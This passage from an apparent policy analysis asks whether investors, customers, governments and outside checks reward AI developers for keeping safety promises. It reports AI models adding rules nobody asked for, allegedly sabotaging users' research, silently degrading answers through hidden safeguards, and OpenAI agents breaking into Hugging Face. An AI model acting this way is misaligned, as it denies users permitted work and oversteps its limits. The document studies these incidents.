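Anthropic's revenue is a simpler explanation for the demand. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, puts it at $16.8 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up 45% from the previous quarter. By the October filing, the company had raised $141 billion, still had $131 billion of it, and had committed to buying roughly $800 billion of computing power. At the closing price, buyers paid about 25 times annualized third-quarter revenue, so they must have expected the company to keep growing very fast.

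Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic wrote the filing with such buyers in mind, playing down both the danger and its willingness to make real sacrifices for safety. The company told investors that it planned to have AI speed up AI research, and that it would lose to its rivals if it failed. It also indicated that it would not slow frontier development unless the rest of the industry did too. If Anthropic had expected investors to reward caution, it would have had good reason to emphasise its own.

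Companies list every danger they can think of in a prospectus, though, partly so that shareholders can't later complain that nobody warned them. The pages about extinction and the pages about beating rivals therefore don't settle whether Anthropic would sacrifice profits to prevent extinction. They do show that the people who bought the shares could have read both.

The structure may be weaker than it looks. Fortune (2026) reported in June that a supermajority of Anthropic's investors could end the trust. Mowshowitz concluded from the October filing that the founders and employees together could overrule it. Public shareholders can't force the company to drop a costly promise, but they also have little protection if the founders drop one.

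SpaceX now owns xAI, which scored far below Anthropic on safety in June. SpaceX raised $75 billion when it went public that month, only 8% less than Anthropic raised. Investors were mostly buying rockets and satellites, so we can't infer what they thought of xAI's promises, but xAI's poor safety record didn't deter them. Google and Meta can pay for much of their AI work out of advertising profits, so they have less need to win investors' trust.

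In the clearest case of investors tying money to a promise, they wanted the promise dropped. The funding round that SoftBank led in 2025 would have shrunk from $40 billion to $20 billion if OpenAI had not restructured, so up to half the money depended on ending the cap on investors' returns. The cap limited their own profits, so their opposition is hardly surprising. They might have been indifferent to a promise about testing models, which would have cost them much less.

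OpenAI could face more pressure of this kind. One critic told Fortune that if OpenAI's structure made it hard to go public at a reasonable valuation, he wouldn't be surprised if the company went back to the state attorneys general and asked them to modify the October 2025 agreement underlying that structure.

Trust probably mattered most to Anthropic's investors at the beginning. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who had long funded work on AI risk, led its first large funding round, which raised $124 million in 2021. He had reason to care about the founders' intentions, and they had no product to attract him instead. The round was less than 0.1% of what Anthropic had raised by October 2026, but without it the company might have taken longer to reach the front. If Samin is right about the impression the leaders gave, some of this early money was a reward for a promise the company did not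 keep. Later investors, who supplied nearly all the capital, profited from the company's change of course.

### Customers who liked a refusal

Anthropic's customers had a chance to reward a kept promise in early 2026, when the company refused to let the Pentagon use its models for autonomous weapons or domestic surveillance. Within days, its app reached the top of Apple's download chart, Axios reported. OpenAI had made its own deal with the Pentagon hours after the refusal, so the public could easily compare the two companies' principles, and people who disapproved of the deal could switch to Anthropic's similar product.

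The surge probably did little for Anthropic's finances. A download chart measures current installs, not how many people keep using the app or pay for it, and Axios was writing too soon after the refusal to know how long the enthusiasm would last. Even if the surge brought in a million subscribers who each paid $20 a month and never left, they would add $60 million a quarter, less than 0.4% of Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter. The dispute was also free publicity, so some of the new users may have heard of Claude for the first time and installed it out of curiosity.

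Businesses, which have more to lose, may have reacted differently. Nolan reports that Anthropic told investors the dispute could lead customers to delay or forgo purchases, or to demand extra protection in their contracts. A company with government contracts might avoid a supplier that the Pentagon has labelled a risk, even if its managers admire the supplier's stand. Customers who can write protections into a contract also have less need to rely on the supplier's reputation.

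The timing also suggests that customers respond to what they can see. Anthropic gave up its promise to pause unilaterally within days of refusing the Pentagon's terms. The pledge it dropped could have delayed a dangerous model by months or years, while the limits it kept affected a small part of its sales. People still downloaded the app in large numbers. Many of them had probably never heard of the Responsible Scaling Policy, and a confrontation with the government was much easier to follow than an amendment to a long technical document.

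Shoppers sometimes pay for ethical promises that are easy to recognise. *Consumer Demand for the Fair Trade Label* (Hainmueller, Hiscox and Sequeira, 2015) reports an experiment in an American grocery chain, where sales of two popular coffees rose by almost 10% when they carried a Fair Trade label instead of a meaningless one. Customers kept buying the more expensive coffee after an 8% price increase, but a 9% increase cut demand for the cheaper one by 30%, so even sympathetic customers may be sensitive to price. The label also meant that an outside body had set and checked the standards, and AI has no equivalent that most customers would recognise.

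### When caution annoys customers

Other customers see Anthropic's caution as a defect. Amodei listed the company's limits on biology questions among its costly decisions, and rivals use those limits as a selling point for their own products. Constantin reports him as saying that they are strict enough for biologists to joke about them. Amodei had a reason to emphasise the cost, but such restrictions could plausibly put off honest users.

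If one biology question in 100,000 comes from someone trying to make a weapon, ten million questions will include 100 dangerous ones. A filter that catches 95% of the dangerous questions and wrongly blocks 1% of the harmless ones would stop 95 dangerous questions and about 100,000 harmless ones. The filter might be well worth having, since a single weapon could kill a great many people. But more than 99.9% of the questions it blocks would come from users who have done nothing wrong, and a competitor without the filter could offer to answer them.

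In November some users went further and accused Claude of sabotage. Pietro Schirano, who says he was once an Anthropic contractor, complained that its models undermine machine learning research "at every stage". Jake Kozloski, the founder of a dating company, said Claude had secretly added rules to ignore users' skin-tone preferences and tampered with a feature for estimating IQ. Pearl (2026), in *One AI Company’s ‘Overcaution’ Seems to Be Many Users’ ‘Sabotage’*, notes that some people were more worried about what Kozloski was trying to build.

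Edwin Wee Arbus, a spokesman for Anthropic, denied that the company had trained Claude to sabotage anything. He thought some of the reports reflected "overcaution", in which the model sticks too rigidly to rules it set itself during a long task. But he said Anthropic had limited some of Claude Fable 5.2's AI research skills during training, to roughly the level of an older model. These complaints came from people who chose to post them online, so they are weak evidence of how common the problem is. Still, Schirano's response shows how easily a dissatisfied customer can take work elsewhere. He built a tool that automatically sends such work to a competing model, so Anthropic could lose the tasks it handles badly while keeping the rest of his business.

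Customers had been angrier in June, when Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 with safeguards that users couldn't see. If the model classified certain work as breaking the rules, the safeguards made its answers less useful, for example by altering the user's prompt, rather than having it refuse or hand the task to another model. This affected people doing AI research, and critics accused Anthropic of using safety to hold back competitors. The company apologised and said it had made the wrong tradeoff.

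Anthropic described these safeguards in the document it published with the model. But a researcher who got a poor answer could not tell whether the model had failed or the safeguards had limited its answer. A precaution can therefore damage trust, and a company that wants customers to think it both careful and honest may have to tell them each time its model refuses, which gives rivals more refusals to point to.

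### Quality against trust

Perhaps the best test of whether customers care more about trust or quality came in the summer of 2026. In July, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into Hugging Face. This was the worst publicly known accident at a frontier developer up to then. If customers mainly rewarded trustworthiness, they should have moved from OpenAI to Anthropic over the following months.

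Instead, Anthropic struggled relative to OpenAI in the third quarter, according to Mowshowitz. He blames the models, saying that people disliked several versions of Claude Opus, the Fable models had problems with data retention, and OpenAI's Astra was impressive. He also mentions claims that customers use less AI in the summer. Anthropic was still growing by 45% a quarter, but customers don't seem to have punished OpenAI for the accident.

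OpenAI's business customers had little reason to react, because the agents had attacked other organisations' systems. A company that used OpenAI's models for its accounts was no worse off. Customers would probably have reacted very differently if OpenAI had leaked their data. The Fable models' data-retention problems are consistent with this, since they concerned what Anthropic did with its customers' information. Businesses may well reward a developer for keeping its promises to them but largely ignore its promises to everyone else.

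## Whether governments reward or punish companies that keep their promises

Governments are also customers, but they can punish a supplier in ways a business can't. In February 2026 the US Defense Department told Anthropic to drop two limits on how the military could use its models. Anthropic refused, and the government then tried to cut it off from all federal business and from every military contractor.

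### Two limits on Claude

The department had used Claude under the limits for about two years. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) recounts that American defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024, and that the department gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after vetting it for 18 months. Anthropic's policy for military users was looser than its public one. It allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence, but always ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. These limits were purely contractual, since Anthropic couldn't see what the department asked Claude to do and had no technical means of stopping it.

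In autumn 2025, while discussing a new military platform, the department told Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept the two on autonomous weapons and surveillance. Amodei argued that Claude wasn't reliable enough for autonomous weapons, and that AI enables kinds of surveillance that existing law wasn't written to address. He repeatedly offered to help the department move to another supplier.

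On 9 January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered his department to put "any lawful use" terms into all its AI contracts. The same strategy, as quoted in *When the court said Orwellian*, judged the risks of moving too slowly to be greater than "the risks of imperfect alignment". The demand was therefore a general policy that would have reached any supplier with similar limits. The dispute then moved quickly:

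- On 24 February Hegseth met Amodei, praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns understandable. He gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept. Otherwise he would declare it a supply chain risk, or perhaps use the Defense Production Act to make it provide Claude without the limits.
- On 26 February Amodei publicly refused.
- On 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth barred military contractors from doing any business with the company, even if it had nothing to do with defence.
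- On 3 March Hegseth formally designated Anthropic a supply chain risk under two different laws.
- On 4 March Emil Michael, the under secretary who had been negotiating with Amodei, emailed him that the two sides were "very close" to a deal. Two days earlier Michael had described Anthropic in a memo as a hostile party.

Hegseth's two threats are hard to reconcile, since one implies that Claude is too dangerous to use and the other that it is essential.

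### Who took the work, and what the refusal cost

OpenAI announced a deal to supply models for classified networks within hours of the ban. It said it shared many of Anthropic's concerns, but Axios reported that critics thought the agreement left broad room for military use, including surveillance of Americans. Amodei dismissed OpenAI's safeguards as "safety theater" in a message to his staff, though he was not a neutral judge of a rival's contract. By June the department was testing models from OpenAI, Google and xAI to replace Claude, according to Tech Times' *The Pentagon Is Racing to Replace Anthropic's Claude* (2026). *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (Biddle, 2026) describes records showing that the military had asked OpenAI for a tool with "minimal refusal rates".

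The defence work went to the companies less bound by their promises. OpenAI had already dropped its ban on military use, Google had dropped its narrower pledge on weapons and surveillance, and xAI had sought such work from the start. This is a fairly pure case of selection against binding promises, though by only one customer.

The government's penalty threatened Anthropic's revenue much more than the loss of its military contract did. The contract was worth at most $200 million over two years, but the company told the court that the government's measures could reduce its 2026 revenue by several billion dollars. More than 100 business customers contacted Anthropic with worries about the dispute. One partner replaced Claude with a competitor's model in its work for the Food and Drug Administration.

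Even so, Anthropic could absorb a $3 billion loss, which would equal about 16 days of revenue at its third-quarter rate. It later shared the lead in capability and held a record stock offering, and the publicity brought its app more users. The harm may have been smaller than Anthropic feared because a judge blocked the measures within a month. A smaller developer that relied on government contracts might not have survived long enough to win in court.

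### What the government was punishing

Anthropic had to sue in two courts because Congress lets only a federal appeals court in Washington hear challenges under one of the two laws. In California, Judge Rita Lin suspended the government's measures on 26 March. In April, the Washington court refused to do the same. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, its judges weighed a "relatively contained" financial risk to one company against interfering with military purchases during a war. The two courts' final rulings were also opposite.

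| | Lin, 27 August | Appeals court, 25 September (2–1) |
|---|---|---|
| What the law covers | An adversary that may sabotage or subvert a military system | Any person who may manipulate a product so that it fails to work |
| Does motive matter? | Yes | No |
| Why the government acted | To punish Anthropic's public criticism | Because Anthropic refused an essential contract term |
| Result | Struck down the designation | Upheld the designation |

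Lin also blocked Trump's government-wide ban and Hegseth's order to contractors, according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). She accepted that the department could choose any supplier. The appeals court did not question Anthropic's intentions. It held that the broader law "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026).

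The courts' disagreement about the government's motive matters for anyone deciding whether to keep a promise. If Lin is right, a company that quietly refused would probably have lost only its contract. She pointed out that officials raised a supply chain risk only after the argument became public. The government replied that it would have seen the same risk if Anthropic had said nothing. On the appeals court's account, refusing was enough for the government to treat the company as a supply chain risk.

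Lin's account isn't entirely reassuring, though. If publicity is what provokes the government, a company faces the heaviest punishment for the refusals that would most improve its reputation.

Judge Karen Henderson, who dissented from the appeals ruling, wrote that whoever replaced Anthropic would have to accept the secretary's demands or risk the same label. Trade associations told Lin that their members feared similar treatment. Even companies that are never threatened may stop offering limits they would have to defend, so one punishment could weaken promises across the industry. This adaptation would be hard to see from outside, because companies don't announce the promises they decide not to make.

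On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the secretary almost unlimited power over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The request was still pending on 20 November, when Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, predicted that the court would grant it because the court had reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018. At the end of November, one designation had been struck down and the other was still in force. After the September ruling, lawyers writing in Law360 (*What Anthropic Security Ruling Means For Gov't Contractors*) advised contractors to consider whether to stop using Anthropic's products entirely.

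### Reliability, obedience and safety

Officials can mean several things when they call a supplier trustworthy. A reliable supplier delivers what it agreed to. An obedient one also changes the agreement when the government asks. A safe one avoids causing serious harm, including to people outside the contract. People who say that trustworthy companies win government support tend to assume that governments want trustworthy suppliers, so their claim depends on which meaning officials have in mind.

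Anthropic was reliable in this narrow sense because it kept to terms that the department had accepted for two years, but it was not obedient. OpenAI looked more obedient because it was willing to step in, but we can infer little from that about whether its models were safer or would work better in a war.

The Pentagon presented its demand as a matter of reliability. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, defends it for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank that backs Trump's agenda. He accepts that a company may criticise the government and turn down its business, but he objects when a supplier the military depends on reserves control over lawful uses, because commanders then can't be sure what will work. Michael said he doubted whether Anthropic would let its software keep working, because one of its executives had asked a contractor about Claude's role in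 a sensitive operation, which press reports identified as the capture of Venezuela's president in January. He also said the company's leaders had suggested that the department call them in real time if it needed an exception to one of the limits, which would work poorly during a battle.

Lin found little to support the fear of a shutdown. Anthropic could not alter or switch off a model once the military had installed it, and Amodei had told the department that he had no objection to the operation. The government then argued that Anthropic could train a future version of Claude to refuse orders. This argument is better, because the military can't use the same model forever, and although the department tests each new version before using it, no test covers every situation. Still, any AI company could do the same thing. Anthropic stood out because officials no longer trusted it, though the government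 conceded that Claude was no riskier than other models whose workings are hard to inspect.

Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict* reports that the Pentagon's spokesman also said in February that it had no interest in the uses Anthropic had ruled out, mass surveillance of Americans and weapons that operate without human involvement. If so, the limits would have prevented very little. The two sides were mostly fighting over who gets to decide, and Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying to seize a "veto" over military operations.

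Anthropic could not have kept both the Pentagon's trust and the public's. If it had given in, the Pentagon might have found it easier to work with, but the public would have learned that a powerful enough customer could remove the company's limits. Giving in might not have won the Pentagon's trust either. The government told Lin it feared that Anthropic might secretly alter a model whatever the contract said, and she took this to mean that accepting the terms would not have spared the company. The argument that trust attracts government support is weakest when the government itself asks a company to drop a promise.

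A strong product seems to have helped Anthropic more than its principles did. In April the company told officials about Mythos, which was then unavailable to the public. Anthropic described Amodei's talks at the White House as productive, and news reports cited by Lin said the National Security Agency and NASA had begun using the model. Hegseth had called the company a threat to national security a few weeks earlier. A developer with an ordinary model would have had less to offer. Leading companies may therefore find it easier to survive keeping a promise, so their success may overstate how well a weaker company would do if it kept one.

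### The June shutdown

Anthropic's relations with the White House soon got worse again. Anthropic released its new flagship models in June, and the White House had shut them down by the middle of the month, according to *Anthropic's AI safety paradox* (Stan, 2026). The shutdown was temporary. Customers were using Anthropic's Fable models in the third quarter, and the company released another version in November.

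This is weak evidence about promises either way. Anthropic had spent months warning about AI, held Mythos back and called for the industry to slow down, but it had also weakened its pledge to pause. The order of events also fits several explanations. Officials may have thought the new models were dangerous, in which case they were being more cautious than the company, or they may have still been angry about February and were punishing it again. They could also have been worried about foreigners getting access to the models, which would have nothing to do with whether Anthropic kept its word.

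It does show that a government can stop a release much faster than competitors can catch up. A developer that has spent years building a reputation for caution may still lose weeks of sales to a decision it didn't expect.

### When governments favoured caution

On 29 September 2026, four days after the appeals court ruled against Anthropic, Amodei met Trump and the heads of other AI companies at the White House. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) describes a one-page agreement with "four layers of controls and auditing", including outside evaluators and independent oversight by boards. Trump called it morally binding, Amodei called it a start, and David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, presented it as the companies accepting responsibility.

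The accord shows that the administration saw some value in safety promises, but it did not reward any company for having kept one. xAI, which had released a model that broke the company's own limit on dishonesty, signed the same accord as Anthropic, which had the best safety score. A company that intended to ignore the accord could sign it without doing any extra safety work and get the same publicity. According to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*, the White House was considering making the terms binding. Careful companies would gain more from binding terms, because their rivals would have to do the same work.

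State laws such as California's SB 53 come closer to this, because they already bind a careful company's rivals too. The benefit depends on how much the law requires of every company. If it only holds companies to their own written commitments, it can favour those that committed to very little.

Voters may push further in this direction. Democrats won both houses of Congress in November 2026. Transformer, a publication about AI policy, judged in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (2026) that campaign groups funded by the AI industry had done poorly and pro-safety groups well. It also thought strong AI legislation had become much more likely, though Trump would still have to sign it. But AI did not seem to decide many races outside some local contests, and voters were choosing between politicians rather than companies. A candidate who wins by promising to regulate AI might regulate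 Anthropic as strictly as xAI, which would help a company that keeps its promises only by removing its disadvantage.

These cases suggest that American officials reward safety when it comes as a general rule or a friendly gesture, but punish a company that uses it to refuse them something. But nearly all of this evidence comes from one administration and one company. A government that wanted the same limits as Anthropic might have rewarded it for keeping to them.

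### Countries as competitors

The argument that those least bound by their promises win also applies to states. Suppose the United States promises to pause dangerous AI development and China doesn't. If the United States keeps its word, China may get superintelligence first and dictate terms to everyone else. States have even more reason than companies to worry about this, because no court can make a rival state keep its promises, and a country that loses can't go and work for the winner. Bessent makes a short version of this argument when he claims that America can't pause because China won't. Hegseth's strategy turns the argument into a rule for buying AI.

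The further ahead a country is, the longer it could keep a promise that slows its AI development. Estimates of how far the best Chinese models trailed the best American ones in 2026 included three months and eight months. The table shows how long each lead would last if the United States slowed down and China continued at its current speed.

| American slowdown | Three-month lead | Eight-month lead |
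|---|---|---|
| 10% | 30 months | 80 months |
| 20% | 15 months | 40 months |
| 50% | 6 months | 16 months |
| Complete pause | 3 months | 8 months |

American developers could therefore keep a promise that slows them by a tenth, such as a promise to test thoroughly, for years without losing their lead, but stopping completely for that long would lose it. If Chinese developers partly learn from American models and research, the figures probably understate how long the lead would last, because slowing the leader would also slow the follower. The figures overstate it if AI is about to speed up its own development, in which case even a short lead might become permanent.

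The claim also assumes that China is less bound. Chinese companies have published less, and some, including Z.ai, have no safety framework of their own. Under its former name, Zhipu, Z.ai joined 15 other companies in signing the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, and agreed to publish a framework by the next summit in early 2025. But the French company Mistral also signed and had no framework either, so the failure is not unique to Chinese companies.

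Chinese companies also face rules that delay their releases. Since August 2023 China has required many public chatbots to go through a security assessment and register with the authorities, and their output must uphold "core socialist values". These rules enforce obedience more than safety, and do little to reduce the risk of catastrophe. A Chinese company that refused a government request on grounds of conscience would presumably fare worse than Anthropic did.

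A state can also fall behind by punishing its own careful companies. In March, during a war, the Pentagon gave its staff 180 days to remove one of the world's best models from their systems, and then spent months testing replacements. Hegseth may have thought this was worth it to have suppliers that would do as he asked. But a military can lose time by insisting on obedience, just as a company can by keeping a promise.

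At least one state has broken an arms control treaty without gaining a decisive advantage. The United States gave up its biological weapons in 1969, and in 1972 it signed a treaty with the Soviet Union and other countries that banned them. The Soviet Union secretly expanded its programme, as Russia's president Boris Yeltsin admitted in 1992, after the Soviet Union had collapsed. Its biological weapons had added little to a nuclear arsenal that already deterred any attack. This example is less reassuring if superintelligence would overpower every other weapon, because a state might then need to cheat successfully on an AI treaty only once to gain a decisive advantage.

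## Whether AI promises can be checked and enforced

Suppose North promises two months of safety tests, skips them, and nobody outside the company finds out. It gains two months on South and keeps the engineers, investors and customers who trust it to run the tests. A company that makes promises and secretly breaks them would then have the best chance of winning. But if outsiders notice within weeks and can delay North by more than two months, skipping the tests could make it lose the race.

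A promise therefore restrains a company only if somebody can see a breach and respond to it. When Anthropic dropped its promise to pause in February 2026, it announced the change, so everybody could see it, but nobody outside the company could reverse it. Conversely, a regulator may be able to impose heavy penalties for skipping tests but have no way of learning that a company skipped them. In Frank's example of honest people and cheats, honesty disappeared once it took too much effort to find out what a partner was like.

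### Pledges with a penalty

*Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2021) adds pledges to the earlier model of a race between safe and unsafe teams. In the main example, an unsafe team still moves 1.5 times as fast as a safe one, and the fastest team takes the whole prize. Before they start, two teams can now agree to play safe. If either refuses, neither is bound. If one agrees and then cheats, the other can slow it down by giving up some of its own speed.

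Teams choose among five strategies:

- Enforcers pledge, play safe if their rival pledges too, and punish a rival that cheats. If the rival refuses to pledge, they play unsafe.
- Passive pledgers do the same but never punish anyone.
- Cheats pledge and then play unsafe.
- Open refusers don't pledge, and play unsafe.
- Quiet safe teams don't pledge, but always play safe.

As before, teams tend to copy whoever earns more. Open refusers become most common when the risk of a setback is low, and enforcers when it is moderate. When the risk is high, most teams play safe without pledging.

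An enforcer loses nothing against an open refuser, because the enforcer plays unsafe too. When two enforcers meet, both play safe, which gives them a higher payoff than playing unsafe if the risk of a setback is above 33%. Above that level, pledging is therefore better than refusing, as long as making the pledge reduces the payoff only slightly. Without pledges, safe conduct spreads only when the risk is above 78%.

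Han and colleagues think teams should be free to refuse a safety promise when the risk of an accident is below 33%, because at that level all of them earn more by moving fast. But they count only the teams' earnings. If an accident would also hurt the public, a 30% risk could be far too high.

Pledges must also survive cheating, and whether they do depends on the punishment. In one example, an enforcer slows a cheat from 1.5 steps a round to 0.5, and itself from 1 to 0.7, so the enforcer wins. In another, the enforcer stops completely when it punishes a cheat, and the cheat wins even at a third of its normal speed. A calculation that ignores the small income from each round shows that cheats in this second example do better than enforcers unless the risk of a setback is above 60%. Passive pledgers make this worse because they earn as much as enforcers while nobody cheats, so they can become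 common, and cheats can then exploit them.

Han and colleagues also model punishment by an outside body, which spares the teams the burden of punishing. The size of the penalty then matters a lot. If it cuts a cheating team's speed from 1.5 to 1.1, cheating still spreads unless the risk is above 70%. If it cuts the speed to 1 or less, cheating brings no advantage at any level of risk. In the researchers' earlier model of a short race, getting caught mattered little because the team lost income but not speed. A fine is unlikely to change who finishes first if the company can afford it, but an order to stop training might.

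The model assumes that a team always notices when its rival cheats, but cheating can leave a team worse off even if detection is less reliable. Suppose getting caught means losing the race, and everybody else keeps their pledges. If cheating carries a 50% risk of a setback, a cheat does worse than an honest team when the chance of getting caught is above one in three. Even if cheating carried no risk of a setback, a two in three chance of getting caught would be enough.

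### Waiting only while a rival waits

*Optimal Release Timing of AI Systems* (Qi, 2026), a preliminary paper, models two companies that each decide when to release an AI system that gets better and safer the longer they work on it. Whoever releases first gets a larger share of the market, so both release too early. Qi finds that voluntary commitments to wait longer can hold if they are public and each company can detect when the other breaks them.

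A hypothetical example shows why quick detection of cheating matters. Suppose two companies promise to wait, and each earns 50 per release if both do. A company that breaks its promise earns 70 on that release, but its rival then stops waiting too, and both earn 40 on each later release. Cheating gains the company 20 once and loses it 10 on every later release, so it pays only if the company cares about fewer than two later releases. If the rival doesn't notice until the company has cheated twice, the gain is 40, and cheating pays if the company cares about fewer than four later releases.

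Qi also warns that compulsory delays could backfire. If companies would otherwise release a model after 12 months, a three-month waiting period makes them declare it finished after nine. They still release in month 12, but with a worse model. Qi assumes that companies can't improve the model while they wait and that a more developed model does less harm. The second assumption is plausible for ordinary faults but not for a model's ability to help hackers.

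### Anthropic's promises about its competitors

Anthropic's current approach resembles the enforcers' strategy in that some of its promises depend on what its rivals do. An appendix to Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect in July, sets out three scenarios.

| Scenario | What Anthropic promises | Must it delay? |
|---|---|---|
| It has, or is about to have, a "highly capable" model, and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one | To make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained | Yes, until it can make the argument or no longer thinks it has a significant lead |
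| It has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or close to one, can make a strong argument that the risk is contained | To reduce risk at least as much as those competitors do | Yes, until it matches them |
| It has strong evidence that a competitor uses a much better safeguard, which Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost | To make a significant effort to match it | Not necessarily |

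Anthropic counts a model as highly capable if it could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. A model also counts if the pace of AI progress doubles, plausibly because of automated research, and seems likely to increase further. In July Anthropic clarified that a model wouldn't meet this second test if the pace held steady, even if progress would have been far slower without AI. A company could therefore rely heavily on AI for its research without triggering the promises to delay.

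Anthropic decides for itself which scenario applies, and warns that it will often have to use its best judgment because it lacks the information to be sure. Its chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy, make the final decision on each risk report. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must also approve a report if it relies heavily on the argument that Anthropic's models add little to the danger from other developers' models.

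These conditions remove most of the penalty for keeping a promise. Anthropic has to give up only its lead when it is ahead, and only has to match its competitors' care when they are careful, so neither promise should cause it to fall behind.

But neither promise covers a close race with one careless competitor, the situation that worries people most. Anthropic and OpenAI shared the lead in late 2026, so Anthropic would have struggled to claim that it was clearly ahead. The promise to match careful competitors applies only if all of them are careful. If five competitors each had an independent 80% chance of showing that they had contained the risk, there would be only a 33% chance that all five did. In the model of pledges, teams race in pairs, so a team that refuses to pledge releases only one opponent from its pledge, whereas one company in the real race might release all the others.

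Anthropic also has little reason to look hard for evidence that would bind it. If it never obtains strong evidence that its competitors are careful, it never has to match them. The promise would be worth much more if a trusted outsider could tell each company what the others were doing. Anthropic says it would strongly consider pausing in other circumstances, but an outsider could hardly prove that it hadn't considered pausing.

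### Who can look inside

By late 2026 there were several ways to check on a developer, but few of them came with a serious penalty.

| Check | What it can detect | What can follow |
|---|---|---|
| Embedded evaluators | Skipped procedures, unreported incidents, problems during training | A critical public report |
| Outside review of risk reports | Weak arguments, missing evidence, unjustified redactions | Published disagreement |
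| Employees | Breaches that managers hide | An internal investigation or a leak to the press |
| California's SB 53 | Departures from a published framework, and false statements about it | A fine of up to $1 million per violation |
| White House accord | Whatever the companies' chosen auditors find | No legal penalty |

Embedded evaluators work inside a company with much the same access as its staff. Amodei calls embedding them the key step in verifying any promise to slow down, and compares them to the supervisors regulators sometimes place inside banks. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that the company had begun giving this access to a team from METR. SecureBio and Accenture also evaluate Anthropic.

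METR has shown some willingness to publish awkward findings. Its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the models the company had on 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but considered it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. The review came out on 5 November, almost four months later. Few companies have led the race for that long, so a check this slow may come too late to affect who is ahead.

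Readers also have to take much of the evidence on trust. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it was removing confidential information that could speed up other developers. METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk and disclose that Anthropic had redacted material. Anthropic's reason may well be sincere, but the race itself then makes promises harder to check, because the details that would convince outsiders could also help competitors.

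SE Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR is not a meaningful check, because it has too few staff, isn't independent enough, and Anthropic can revoke any authority it has. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of those employees. Anthropic's policy partly addresses this by barring people from reviewing a risk report under its formal procedure if they have a financial interest in Anthropic, or a relative, partner or housemate who works there. But the policy doesn't exclude friends of Anthropic employees, though friends can also find it hard to criticise each other.

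METR's November findings, published after Gyges wrote, are some evidence against the charge that METR can't be candid. The objection that it lacks authority is stronger. Anthropic invited METR in voluntarily, whereas a bank can't dismiss its supervisors. METR also can't stop a training run or a release. Anthropic must obtain a full outside review only when its report covers a highly capable model and redactions prevent readers from judging the risk, though the trust can ask for one at other times. A separate yearly review checks whether the company followed its main procedures, not whether its decisions were safe.

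Employees may notice a breach sooner than an evaluator would. On 29 September, as Basu recounts, the *New York Times* reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. Anthropic promises not to use contracts to stop staff from raising safety concerns. If each of the 200 or more employees who see its complete risk reports independently had a 1% chance of exposing a serious breach, the chance that at least one would expose it would be at least about 87%. If each of 200 employees had a 0.1% chance, the overall chance would be only about 18%. Employees with valuable shares might be closer to 0.1%.

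### What the law can punish

SB 53 goes further than a voluntary policy because California's attorney general can sue a large developer for not following its own published framework. Developers must also report critical safety incidents to the state, normally within 15 days, and may not retaliate against certain employees who report serious dangers. These duties make it riskier to break a promise secretly.

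The law does much less to stop a company from dropping a promise openly. A developer can change its framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. As Qi points out, the law requires companies to disclose information, not to show that their models meet a standard. The state also can't fine Anthropic simply for breaking the more detailed promises in its RSP, which is separate from its SB 53 framework. Anthropic revised the RSP four times between April and July 2026. Some changes made it stricter, such as giving the trust a say over outside reviewers, but frequent revision makes it harder for outsiders to know what to check.

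The fines are also small compared with AI companies' revenue. In the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic was bringing in revenue at a rate of about $1 million every eight minutes. Bad publicity from a lawsuit might hurt a company more, and several violations would bring several fines. But if a breach saved a company a week, the fine alone would hardly deter it.

Lawsuits over actual harm could cost far more. Amodei argues that AI companies should pay for harm they cause by failing to take reasonable care, even if they complied with AI legislation. Mowshowitz (2026) agrees in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, but thinks liability isn't enough on its own. A court can make a company compensate the victims of a cyberattack, but it can't do much after a catastrophe that leaves no one alive to sue, hear the case or pay damages.

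Kanchwala (2026) notes in *Which Tech Leaders Signed The Voluntary Super Intelligence Accord* that the White House accord is not legally binding, though it mentions possible future laws.

### The September agreement to slow down

According to *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026), the leaders of four rival companies endorsed a slower pace of AI development within nine hours on 12 September 2026. That morning, Dario Amodei published his first essay on pacing. Elon Musk wrote that "Dario is right", Sam Altman agreed that "we need to pace the frontier", and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind called the direction correct but said the details needed work.

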